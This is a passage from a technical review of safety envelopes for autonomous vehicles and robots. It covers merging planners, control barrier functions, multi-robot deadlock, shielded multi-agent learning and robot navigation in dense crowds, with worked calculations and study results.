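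These samples are small. The adjacent-lane percentages are impossible with 20 runs, since 37.5% of 20 is 7.5 merges. They fit 16 runs, which would mean the new planner merged 12 times and the next-best planner 10 times, a very small difference. Even a result of 12 merges against 6 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. On the ramp, no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. But the new planner had the best merge, collision and deadlock rates in all three manoeuvres, so the evidence that it is better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it is.

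The planner has no safety envelope. It heavily penalizes movements with a high collision probability but does not forbid them. In the adjacent-lane test, its car was travelling at about 3.4 m/s and ended up an average of 5.9 m from the car it had merged beside, compared with 9.2 m for the planner that predicted first. If the other car was behind, RSS with the values from the worked merge would require 7.3 m. A filter enforcing that distance would then have blocked the new planner's typical merge but allowed the more cautious planner's.

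### Accepting a stated risk

Some envelopes allow a small, stated probability of failure. In *Probabilistic Safety-Assured Adaptive Merging Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2021) apply this idea to a control barrier function, which limits how fast a car may approach the edge of the safe set. An automated car and a human-driven car are heading for the point where a slip road joins the main road, and must stay at least $R$ metres apart. If $d$ is the distance between them, the safety margin is $h = d^2 - R^2$, and the car must choose an acceleration that satisfies

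$$\Pr\big(\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0\big) \ge 0.99$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant $\alpha$ sets how boldly the car may use up the margin. Ignoring uncertainty for a moment, two cars heading straight towards each other's position may close the distance at no more than

$$\frac{\alpha\,(d^2 - R^2)}{2d}$$

With $R$ at 8 m and $\alpha$ at 1, this limit is 8.4 m/s when the cars are 20 m apart, 1.8 m/s at 10 m and zero at 8 m. With $\alpha$ at 15, the car may still be closing at 7.3 m/s when it is only 8.5 m away. The minimum distance is the same in both cases, but the higher $\alpha$ lets the car slow down much later.

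Lyu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in a merge with two human-driven cars and a minimum distance of 5 m. From one starting position, the automated car merged between the two when $\alpha$ was 1 and ahead of both when it was 15. From another, it merged behind both when $\alpha$ was 1 and between them when it was 15. This supports part of the case for RSS, since a designer can make a car more assertive without changing its minimum distance.

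A high $\alpha$ can leave the car needing to brake harder than it can, and a low $\alpha$ can rule out every available acceleration. Lyu and colleagues' method recalculates $\alpha$ at each step and raises it when the preferred value would leave no permitted action. In their comparison, a filter with a fixed $\alpha$ ran out of permitted actions and then violated the minimum distance, while the adaptive filter maintained it. The adaptive method also kept the 8 m distance in all 400 trials with random starting positions, speeds and driving styles.

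This model represents uncertainty as random variation in each vehicle's motion, which follows a bell curve. A 99% requirement leaves a margin of 2.3 standard deviations. Allowing only one failure in a million would require 4.8, so a guarantee that is 10,000 times stricter requires only about twice the margin. But this holds only if the bell curve is still accurate for very rare events. Random variation around a steady speed is a poor model of a driver who suddenly decides to close a gap.

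The 99% also applies to each moment of the merge, not to the merge as a whole. Failing the condition once doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because the speed limit takes effect well before the cars reach the minimum distance. A regulator therefore can't tell from the figure how many merges would end in a crash.

A limit on the probability of a collision alone does not distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses conditional value at risk, which accounts for severity. If a planner simulates a merge 1,000 times and the measure covers the worst 5% of outcomes, its value is the average severity of those 50 outcomes.

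Wongpiromsarn applies it to a ranked list of rules. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by not making the driver behind brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. Each rule $i$ has an acceptable level of risk, $\gamma_i$. If a plan $\pi$ has risk $q_i(\pi)$, only the excess counts against it:

$$e_i(\pi) = \max\{q_i(\pi) - \gamma_i,\ 0\}$$

Once a plan's collision risk is acceptable, the planner gives no credit for reducing it further and moves to the next rule. This prevents it from giving up a merge to slightly reduce a risk that is already acceptable. It also limits the penalty for making another driver brake. The car may cause someone to slow down, and may enter a gap shorter than three seconds when the higher rules leave no better option.

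The simulated merge was a fairly gentle test of this ranking. The starting plan ignored the surrounding cars, but its collision and gap risks were already acceptable. It exceeded the limit on the rear driver's braking by 0.28 m/s². The algorithm removed this excess in under a millisecond and reached its final plan within 22 milliseconds, excluding traffic simulation. That speed is promising, but the test didn't include a merge in which the collision limit conflicted with progress.

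### Keeping the strict guarantee and planning around it

A car can sometimes make more progress without weakening its guarantee. In fail-safe planning, the car plans its intended movement together with an emergency manoeuvre that would keep it safe afterwards, whatever others do within the assumptions. It makes the next part of the movement only if it has found such a manoeuvre, and it keeps the previous manoeuvre ready in case it can't find a new one. Because the planner searches for both together, it can choose a movement that preserves an escape, whereas a separate filter can only interrupt a movement that doesn't.

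Suppose a car waiting at the edge of a traffic lane must travel 10 m to clear it. If the car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², crossing takes about 3.2 seconds. In that time, a car that approaches at 14 m/s and also accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 54 m, so the crossing car needs a gap at least that long.

Now suppose the car rolls towards the lane at 3 m/s. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², it can still stop before the lane until it is 2.25 m away. If it commits at that point, it clears the lane in about 2.3 seconds and needs a gap of only 38 m, under the same worst-case assumption about the approaching driver. The gap is 16 m shorter because the car kept moving while it delayed its commitment. Its approach also shows the other driver that it is trying to cross.

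Delaying commitment works well at crossings because the danger ends when the car leaves the other driver's path. A safety proof for an intersection mainly has to show that two vehicles will not occupy the same area at the same time. After a merge, however, the car stays in front of the other driver, so the guarantee has to cover an emergency stop. Delaying commitment helps the merging car find a gap but does little to shorten the gap it needs.

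The emergency manoeuvre also has to be safe. Lyu and colleagues criticise methods that fall back on full braking whenever they find no permitted action, because a vehicle may be close behind. A merging car that is still in its own lane can often stop without affecting the traffic beside it, but once it has crossed the line, stopping may be its most dangerous option.

Messages between vehicles can shorten the required gap, because a car can rely on what another car has promised to do instead of assuming the worst case. In the worked merge at 25 m/s, the automated car needed 78 m behind it to allow for how a human driver might react. Suppose the car behind is also automated and accepts a radio request to make room. If it promises not to accelerate, to respond within 0.2 seconds and to brake at 6 m/s² if necessary, the required gap falls to 18 m.

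Most of those 18 m are needed because the merging car might brake at 8 m/s². If all three cars also committed not to brake harder than 6 m/s², and the merging car also responded within 0.2 seconds, it would need only 5 m behind and 5 m ahead. Including its own length, it would need 15 m in total, which easily fits in the average gap of 45 m.

But a promise about braking only limits what the leading car's software does, and the car could still stop abruptly if it hit something. An agreement that covered such a crash would require longer gaps. The follower may also refuse the request, and a human driver in an older car cannot receive it. Until most vehicles can exchange and keep such promises, a car will still have to negotiate many merges through its movements.

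### Drivers who yield by design

The simulated drivers in these studies differ greatly in how they treat a merging car. Hu's opponent tries to cause a failure. In Lyu and colleagues' trials, the human-driven cars keep a steady speed apart from random variation, so they neither make room nor close the gap. Wongpiromsarn's drivers respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all, but never before part of the merging car has crossed the line. Wongpiromsarn's simulation therefore omits the indicating and drifting that human drivers use to ask for room.

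An assertive planner benefits when most simulated drivers yield. A planner that enters every gap and crashes whenever the other driver doesn't make room would crash in 5% of simulated merges if 95% of simulated drivers yield. It would crash in 20% of real merges if only 80% of real drivers yield. If the researchers make every simulated driver yield, it would never crash in the test and would probably be the fastest planner.

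In Mustafa and colleagues' on-ramp simulations, the two planners that collided most often were also the quickest, merging in 7.5 and 7.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 for the new planner. The collisions happened when planners misjudged drivers who refused to yield. If the researchers had simulated only cooperative drivers, those two planners might well have ranked best.

A simulation can be too easy for the planner even with a realistic mix of cooperative and uncooperative drivers. Simulated drivers typically notice the other car every time and follow a fixed formula, whereas real drivers may be looking at a phone or may change their minds halfway through. If the planner uses that same formula to predict behaviour, it will also seem better at predicting people than it is. Mustafa and colleagues reduce this problem by using a neural network for prediction and a separate formula to control the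 simulated drivers. But the network learned how people respond to traffic in general, and they may respond differently to a car they know will brake for them.

Drivers who never yield create the opposite bias by making assertive planners look dangerous and cautious ones look sensible. Researchers could report results separately for each level of driver cooperativeness to show how much a planner's advantage depends on the mix of drivers.

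### One system with both faults

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 basic skills. The study ran 783 situations three times each in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track, and counted a skill as failed if there was even one collision. The system passed six skills and failed eight. It received the exact positions of other road users, so faulty sensors can't explain the results.

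It made opposite mistakes at roundabouts. When it had to join traffic already on the roundabout, it collided in 8 of 120 runs and braked harder than it needed to in most of the others. In the 27 runs where Liu and colleagues could measure the gap, it entered the shared space at least 4.5 seconds after the other car had cleared it. They regard 1.5 to 2 seconds as normal.

Once on the roundabout, the system collided with joining cars in 102 of 222 runs. It usually began braking within a second and a half, but in 96 of the 102 collisions its average braking was 0.5 m/s² or less, while avoiding the typical collision required nearly ten times as much. Liu and colleagues link this to a rigid approach to right of way, in which the system doesn't respond to an aggressive driver until that driver enters its path.

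In six of these collisions, it showed both faults within a few seconds. It went ahead of the joining car, then braked almost to a stop just past the point where their paths met, and the other car hit it from behind.

The researchers also had it drive about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic, where it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. On one lap it stopped during a left turn on a green light because its prediction software, which didn't account for traffic lights, predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Accounting for the lights would have prevented this unnecessary stop without reducing protection against drivers who obey them.

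The physical track tests were only a small demonstration. A real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and crashed in similar ways. Separately, a Tesla running the company's own driving software avoided a dummy car or a dummy child in all ten tests.

Liu and colleagues' results show that a car can be both too cautious and too dangerous, so making it bolder or more timid in every situation would fix one fault and worsen the other. Because they treated Autoware as a black box, their results don't show whether a formal envelope caused any of its hesitation.

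A well-chosen envelope might have helped with both. When following another car, Autoware typically stayed about 8.5 seconds behind, which is about 70 m at 8.3 m/s. RSS with the values from the worked merge would require only about 7 m at that speed. The same rules would have required Autoware to brake firmly for a driver cutting in on the roundabout, even though Autoware had right of way.

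## Multi-robot and multi-agent learning studies

Most of the simulated cars in those studies met drivers who had no safety envelope. When every robot has a safety filter, the robots can deadlock. Researchers have worked out exactly how this happens for one common kind of filter. Others have trained robots to compete or cooperate under safety limits to see how much the limits reduce their performance.

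### Two robots that meet head-on

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse what happens when every robot has a control barrier function, the kind of limit on closing speed that Lyu and colleagues used for merging. If two robots are $d$ metres apart and must stay at least $D$ apart, their safety margin is again $h = d^2 - D^2$. Without an allowance for uncertainty, the constraint is

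$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant $\gamma$, like $\alpha$ in the merge, sets how fast the margin may shrink. Grover and colleagues divide the constraint equally, so each robot may move towards the other at no more than

$$\frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D^2)}{4d}$$

Each robot has a simple planner that always proposes a velocity straight toward its goal. The filter then selects the closest permitted velocity.

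Suppose the two robots are on a line, each with its goal beyond the other, with $D$ = 1 m and $\gamma$ = 1 per second, and both planners propose going faster than the filters allow. At 3 m apart, each robot may approach at up to 0.67 m/s. Two seconds later they are 1.44 m apart and moving at 0.19 m/s each. Five seconds after the start they are 1.03 m apart and each moving at about a centimetre per second. They end up facing each other 1 m apart, and neither reaches its goal.

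The constraint limits only movement towards the other robot, so the robots can move sideways even at the minimum distance. But the planner proposes going straight ahead, and the filter never adds sideways movement because that would take the result further from the proposal. With this combination of planner and filter, the robots can't get past each other, though a planner that looked further ahead could find a way.

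Grover and colleagues prove that the robots stop like this however strongly each planner pulls towards its goal, so giving one robot a stronger pull than the other doesn't help. However, two robots stop only if they are lined up exactly with their goals. If they are 1 m apart, the minimum distance, and each planner proposes 1 m/s, a misalignment of a thousandth of a radian is enough for them to slide round until they are side by side, which takes about four seconds. In experiments with real wheeled robots, sensor noise made exact alignment so hard to arrange that Grover and colleagues had to start each pair already in deadlock.

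Grover and colleagues proved that three identical robots will deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each heads for a point directly opposite. They also saw three real robots deadlock this way. In their simulations, three robots had four possible deadlocked arrangements, while four robots had 18.

Walls also make deadlock more likely because they stop agents from moving sideways to get around each other. Two robots at a doorway, or two cars on a single-lane street, can get stuck even when they aren't perfectly aligned.

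### Breaking the symmetry

Grover and colleagues resolve deadlock by having robots that have stopped short of their goals rotate around each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places, then drive on. They prove that two robots won't fall back into deadlock, and they tested the method on groups of two and three. They rejected the simplest remedy, nudging the robots at random, because a nudge could bring robots closer than the minimum distance, and because the controller that caused the deadlock could cause another when it resumes. Their method needs space to turn, and every robot has to run the same routine, so it is of little use to a car facing a human driver.

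Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, try to prevent deadlock at doorways and corridor junctions by adjusting speeds before the robots meet. Suppose two robots of length $l$ are both a distance $d$ from a doorway. For one to be completely through when the other arrives, it has to cover $d + l$ while the other covers $d$. Its speed must therefore be at least

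$$1 + \frac{l}{d}$$

times the other's. At one robot length from the doorway, this ratio is 2. At 1.8 m, roughly where the robots started in the doorway tests, a robot half a metre long needs a ratio of only 1.28. An early adjustment can therefore be small, like the slight change of pace with which one person lets another through a door.

Chandra and colleagues require a speed ratio of 2 throughout, and the robots make the smallest combined change of speed that achieves it. If the robots are moving at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s, one speeds up to 1.16 m/s and the other slows to 0.58 m/s. Each robot works this out from what it can see. When their speeds are exactly equal, there is no unique answer, so a central program runs an auction to decide who goes first. Chandra and colleagues report that their method was safer and smoother than the alternatives they tested, in simulation and on real robots with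 wheels or legs.

When a robot encounters a person, only the robot adjusts its speed. If the robot is moving at 0.9 m/s and the person at 1.0 m/s, the robot slows to 0.5 m/s. If those speeds are reversed, it should speed up to 1.8 m/s, but two of the robots used in the study can't exceed 1.5 m/s. They therefore fall short of the required speed ratio, and the guarantee of no deadlock no longer holds. The guarantee also assumes that the person keeps a steady speed, which isn't true if the person politely slows down while the robot is slowing down for them.

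Fixed rules such as keeping right can also break the symmetry. In their review of earlier work, Chandra and colleagues say such rules perform better than random nudges, but many don't work for more than three robots. First come, first served is easy to implement but can cause long waits when several vehicles arrive at once.

### Rules that every vehicle follows

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) proposes a common contract for self-driving cars. If every car followed it, each could predict the others much better and choose mutually beneficial actions. The contract would also make it easier to assign blame when something went wrong. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) develops rules that guarantee safety and progress, provided that every vehicle follows them.

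Progress has to be proved separately, because sensible rules can still produce a deadlock. If four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment and each must give way to the car on its right, all four wait indefinitely. The rules need a further step that always selects one car to go first, such as comparing numbers assigned to the cars in advance.

Neither proof holds once one vehicle stops following the rules, and the outcome then depends on what the other cars do. If they enter the junction at full speed because it is their turn under the rules, a driver who goes out of turn may hit them. If they each keep an envelope that allows for rule-breakers, they can stop in time but may make less progress, because a driver who always goes out of turn or never takes their turn can hold them up.

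A central system can enforce the rules by controlling who may move. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes software that uses vehicles' positions and speeds to decide which of them to authorise, so that their combined behaviour obeys the traffic rules by construction. In its model of merging, the joining vehicle must give way to traffic with priority. Obeying this rule keeps the merge safe, but the rule doesn't require any vehicle to open a gap. The software also can't control human drivers who move without requesting permission.

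### What a perfect filter preserves

Filters might also make a robot easy to beat. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in zero-sum games between two robots, where one robot gains whatever the other loses. A robot that violates a safety limit loses the game at once.

Their theorem concerns an ideal filter. For each robot $i$, let $\Omega^i$ be the set of all states from which it can stay safe whatever its opponent does. An action $a^i$ counts as safe in state $s$ if it keeps the robot in that set whatever action $a^{-i}$ the opponent takes:

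$$\mathcal{A}^i_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a^i : P(\Omega^i \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) = 1 \ \text{ for every } a^{-i} \,\}$$

A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. Wu and colleagues prove that if both robots have perfect filters and play an equilibrium of the filtered game, an opponent that also takes only safe actions cannot exploit either of them.

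The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one robot could gain by switching to another safe policy. Its filter would pass every action of that policy unchanged, so the robot would gain just as much from the same switch in the filtered game. But the robots are already at an equilibrium of the filtered game, where no robot can gain by switching.

The theorem assumes that the game is zero-sum, that the robots start in a state where both can stay safe, and that the rules always assign blame for a violation to exactly one robot. More importantly for road traffic, it also assumes that both sides use only safe policies. If waiting is the only safe action for either party at a narrow gap, each has only one safe policy, so neither can exploit the other by switching to a different safe one. A less careful opponent could still go first every time, as in the game of chicken.

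The theorem therefore shows that a perfect filter adds no weaknesses beyond those of playing safe. How much an agent loses by playing safe still depends on the worst-case assumption that defines the safe actions.

### Training with a filter and adding one later

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated contest between two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide. The robots start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one that was approaching the other faster counts as having caused it.

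They first trained the filter, using one neural network trained to stay safe and another trained to make it fail. This produced a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each action is. With the filter in place, they then trained policies to win the game against current and earlier versions of their opponents. The filter searched for a safe action close to the one each policy proposed, and used the fallback if it couldn't find one.

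For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of policy to win and stay safe without a filter. One method ended the training game at each violation, another subtracted a penalty, and two kept violations within a budget. They then tested these policies with and without the filter added after training. They also ran an asymmetric version of the game, in which one robot attacks a line and the other defends it. Arrows in the table show the change from adding the filter after training.

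| Training method | Symmetric: games won (%) | Symmetric: games without a violation (%) | Asymmetric: games won (%) | Asymmetric: games without a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter in place | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
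| Budget, limited policy updates | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| Budget, adjustable penalty | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training raised the safe rate by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed the win rate by at most 7.4 points. In the asymmetric game, it cut the win rates of three of the four policies by 10 to 22 points. Policies trained without the filter had never learned which actions it would allow, so it kept interrupting them when they proposed unsafe ones. Policies trained with the filter had learned to avoid most of these interruptions.

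This complicates the view that a filter is useful because it works with any planner. The same filter was part of the best player but made several others worse when it was added after they were finished. A car company that adds an envelope to a finished planner might see the hesitation that critics attribute to envelopes in general. The evidence comes from one type of robot and two closely related games, but the effect is large.

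Wu and colleagues also observed that robots trained with the filter learned feints and sudden changes of direction noticeably earlier. They think this is because the filter steadied the robots near danger, leaving them free to practise tactics. A feint works only if the opponent reacts to it, so a filtered robot can still send signals that others act on, at least in this game.

### How hard the filtered robot was to exploit

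Wu and colleagues estimated exploitability in the symmetric game by finding the opponent that did best against each policy and subtracting that opponent's loss rate from its win rate. Exploitability was 0.11 for the policy trained with the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the others. If no games were drawn, the best opponent won about 55% of its games against the filtered policy and 77% to 88% against the others.

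Some of these opponents had no filter, so the filtered policy held up against recklessness that the theorem doesn't cover. But the comparison favored the filtered policy, which was the strongest in the pool and mostly faced weaker players, while the other policies had to face it. An opponent trained specifically to beat it could reveal weaknesses that these players didn't.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the robots in the experiment, because their learned filter is imperfect. The policy trained with it still violated a safety limit in 10% of games. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be proved about imperfect filters.

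They then tested a real robot against a person in the asymmetric game, ten times in each role. As attacker, the robot trained with the filter reached the line seven times and avoided a violation eight times. As defender, it held out seven times and avoided a violation nine times. The best alternative, which was trained in games that ended at a violation, reached the line five times and held out six times. These differences could easily be due to chance.

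One of the policies trained with a violation budget committed no violations in ten games as defender, but it also failed to stop the person in any of them. It moved passively around the field without contesting the person's path.

### Why winning a contest doesn't show cooperation

These results bear on whether a filtered robot has to give in to an opponent, but not on whether it can cooperate, because in a zero-sum game a robot never benefits from letting its opponent through. In a merge, by contrast, a driver who makes room may lose a second but save both parties a much longer standstill.

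Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which their goals differ. Two drivers at a merge face both risks, because they share the goals of avoiding a crash and keeping traffic moving, but each may prefer to go first. Success in a pure contest provides evidence about how agents handle conflict, but little about whether they can avoid miscoordination.

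Equilibria are also less useful when the parties share a goal. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and the expected result is always the same. In a shared task, keeping left and keeping right can both be equilibria, but if one robot has learned to keep left and the other to keep right, they block each other, like the two language models that followed different countries' driving rules.

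The main argument in Wu and colleagues' proof doesn't require the game to be zero-sum. It would also show that an equilibrium between two filtered robots in a shared task remains an equilibrium among safe policies. But the outcome may still be a poor one, and the argument doesn't establish which equilibrium two robots should choose if they have never worked together.

### Shields in cooperative learning

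In machine learning, researchers often call a safety filter a shield. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) group shields with other methods that change an action before an agent carries it out, and contrast them with methods that limit how training may change the agent's policy. A shield can rule out a collision at every step if its model and assumptions are right. Limits on training usually control only the average amount of danger, so they can make crashes rarer but not rule them out. Chandra and colleagues make a similar criticism of robots that learn to navigate by trial and error, because penalties for coming too close don't strictly guarantee safety.

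A shield that checks a whole team's actions together can allow moves that separate shields would have to forbid. In the worked merge, an automated follower's promise to respond quickly and brake firmly greatly shortened the gap required behind the merging car. A shared shield wouldn't need the promise because it could make the follower brake. But if a human driver joins the traffic, the shield has to rely on assumptions about that driver, as a single car's filter does. Separate shields can also deadlock, like the filters of the two robots that met head-on.

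CARGO (Causal Attribution and Responsibility-Guided Optimization), which Teng and colleagues released in November 2026, relies on limits during training. It trains a group of automated cars to merge from a slip road among simulated human drivers, and is designed to identify which cars helped or endangered which others.

During training, CARGO gives a car extra reward when its action makes another car more likely to do something that benefits the group. It also estimates how much risk each car could have avoided by acting more safely, based on the worst quarter of predicted outcomes. The cars responsible for the most avoidable risk have to change their behaviour the most. Before accepting a new set of policies, the method checks that each car's estimated safety cost is below a limit by some margin. If it can't find a change that passes, it keeps the old policies.

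This machinery runs only during training. Afterwards, the cars act on their learned policies alone, with no filter to check their actions. Teng and colleagues prove some results about the training updates, but these hold only if the risk estimates are accurate enough. CARGO reduces crashes, but they acknowledge that its safety margins "do not establish unconditional safety".

The evaluation used 300 simulated episodes at each of three traffic densities. An episode counted as a success only if every car that started on the slip road merged and there were no crashes.

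| Traffic density | Success (%) | Crash (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Medium | 50.7 | 2.7 | 46.7 |
| High | 31.0 | 4.7 | 64.3 |

At high density, CARGO had a clearly higher success rate and a clearly lower crash rate than the seven other methods, whose best figures were 18.7% and 10.7%. Its success rate of 31% is low partly because a run counts as a success only if every car on the slip road merges. With four or five cars there, a 31% success rate would mean that each car had about a 77% chance of merging, if their results were independent.

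Even so, almost two-thirds of the dense-traffic episodes ended with no crash but at least one car still not merged. These cars had no formal envelope, so something else must have kept them from merging, possibly learned caution or competition between several cars for the same gaps. Before attributing a stranded car to its envelope, researchers therefore need to consider whether a car with the same planner would have merged without one.

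When Teng and colleagues removed the reward for helping others, the rate of successful merges in dense traffic fell from 31% to 2.3%, and the crash rate rose from 4.7% to 19.3%. This suggests that learning to help each other was essential for merging and made it safer. However, the result applies to cars that trained as a team, and the simulated human drivers didn't learn.

Removing the safety checks, along with the calculation of each car's responsibility, raised the crash rate to 14.3% and cut the success rate to 11%. The extra crashes account for at most half of the lost successes, so in this simulation the checks seem to have helped cars merge as well as avoid crashes. When the method kept the checks but held every car equally responsible, the average speed in dense traffic fell from 22 to 13.9 m/s, and only 13% of episodes succeeded.

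## Experiments with people in crowds and in cars

Simulated drivers and pedestrians respond only in the ways their programmers chose. In a university cafeteria, on a test track and in driving simulators, researchers have watched real people make room for a robot, misread it and stand in its way for fun.

### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem, which affects robots that predict everyone's movements before choosing a path. When the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people are walking through the same crowd without trouble.

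One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a robot knows a person's present position and velocity exactly, and treats changes of pace and direction as random accelerations. The typical error in its prediction after $t$ seconds is then

$$\sigma(t) = \sigma(1)\, t^{3/2}$$

If the robot can predict a person's position to within 0.4 m one second ahead, it can predict it only to within 3.2 m four seconds ahead. Two people 6 m apart would then seem to block all the space between them. A hard guarantee based on the same kind of forecast makes this worse, because it has to cover everything a person could do. Someone who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 8 m after four seconds.

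Better forecasts solve the problem in a sparse crowd. But Trautman (2013) argues in the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that in a dense crowd, the robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's future path exactly. Suppose a row of people is walking towards a robot with 0.6 m between them, and the robot needs 1 m to pass. If two neighbours each moved aside by 0.2 m, it could get through. But even a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there doesn't include that gap, so the robot goes round the whole group or creeps along a wall.

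This argument applies only to forecasts that ignore the robot's influence on other people. Trautman and Krause's remedy was to treat the robot as another member of the crowd. Their model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution for each person's future path and one for the robot's. It multiplies these together, then multiplies the result by a factor that makes near-collisions unlikely:

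$$\psi = \prod_{i<j}\ \prod_{\tau} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-|f_i(\tau) - f_j(\tau)|/2h^2}\right)$$

Here $f_i(\tau)$ is the position of person or robot $i$ at time $\tau$. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much closeness lowers the joint probability of the paths, and $h$ sets the distance over which it does so. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $2h^2 = 0.5$, with distances in metres, each moment that two paths are 2 m apart multiplies their joint probability by 0.98, each moment at half a metre multiplies it by 0.63, and paths that meet have a probability of zero.

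The robot finds the most probable set of paths for itself and the people around it, takes the next step along its own path, and repeats the calculation. In a dense crowd, several people usually change course slightly in the most probable set, so the robot's plan relies on others making room. The method makes close approaches unlikely but does not forbid them, so it is not a safety envelope.

### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

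In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this method in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 m through a 20 m² area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The customers were not following a script, although signs at the doors warned them about the robot. People hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the team gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

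Over about three months, the team collected 488 runs with five ways of controlling the robot:

- A noncooperative planner predicted each person's path separately and assumed that nobody would react to the robot.
- A cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes and assumed that each person had one known destination.
- An extended cooperative planner also allowed for several possible destinations, such as different food counters.
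- A reactive planner drove straight ahead at up to 0.3 m/s, always choosing the fastest speed that it classified as safe.
- Six people took turns driving the robot by remote control.

The team counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot, so some of these runs may have been harmless stand-offs.

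| Planner | Runs | Unsafe (%) | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63 | 63 |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28 | 42 |
| Extended cooperative | 108 | 19 | 32 |

The cooperative planners made a larger share of their runs in sparse crowds, so the last column reweights their results to match the mix of densities that the noncooperative planner faced. This reduces the extended planner's advantage from a factor of 3.3 to about 2, which is still much too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two cooperative planners could be due to chance.

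Trautman and colleagues explain that the noncooperative planner found few safe paths through the crowd and tended to follow the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. The cooperative planners went into the crowd, and people made room. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all three planners consistently failed. Even the remote operators found such crowds extremely difficult to navigate.

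The reactive planner most resembled a safety filter. The team tuned it to be as bold as possible while always remaining safe, and it had no unsafe runs. But it slowed sharply as the crowd grew denser, and above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward until enough people had left. The extended cooperative planner was nearly as fast as the remote operators at most densities.

This is good evidence that a simple robot can be perfectly safe and still freeze. It is weaker evidence that the safety limit caused the freezing, because the reactive planner could not steer. A robot with the same limit that could turn might have got through denser crowds. An operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it.

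### Crowd research since then

A robot can also avoid freezing by keeping away from places where it is likely to get stuck. In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), the robot predicts which pedestrians are about to close off the space ahead, draws a zone around their predicted positions and makes the smallest turn that avoids it. The method doesn't assume that anyone will cooperate, and in difficult tests it reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. A planner like this could work well with a safety filter, since it would keep the robot out of situations where the filter has to stop it. But Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that a robot can't easily avoid freezing altogether in very dense crowds unless people help.

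*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) presents a robot that infers how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead it plans. Trautman (2017) notes in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that a planner is too cautious if it underestimates cooperation and too aggressive if it overestimates it.

It is hard to tell how much progress these methods represent. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or include tests in crowds denser than those used in development. The simulated benchmark in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) has 20 people in a 12-metre square, or 0.14 per square metre, about a quarter of the density at which the reactive planner in the cafeteria stopped. The simulated people avoid each other but ignore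 the robot, so it can't succeed by pushing through and relying on them to move, or by asking for room.

One concern is that a robot can reach its goal quickly by pushing through and leaving everyone else to avoid it. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) measures how much of the avoiding each party does, using simulated people who react to the robot. A robot with a short-sighted planner did about 3% of the avoiding, while the people did about 64%. When the robot moved by the same rules as the people, its share rose to about 33%. A crowd study that reports only collisions and travel times would miss this difference.

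### Swapping lanes with an escape route

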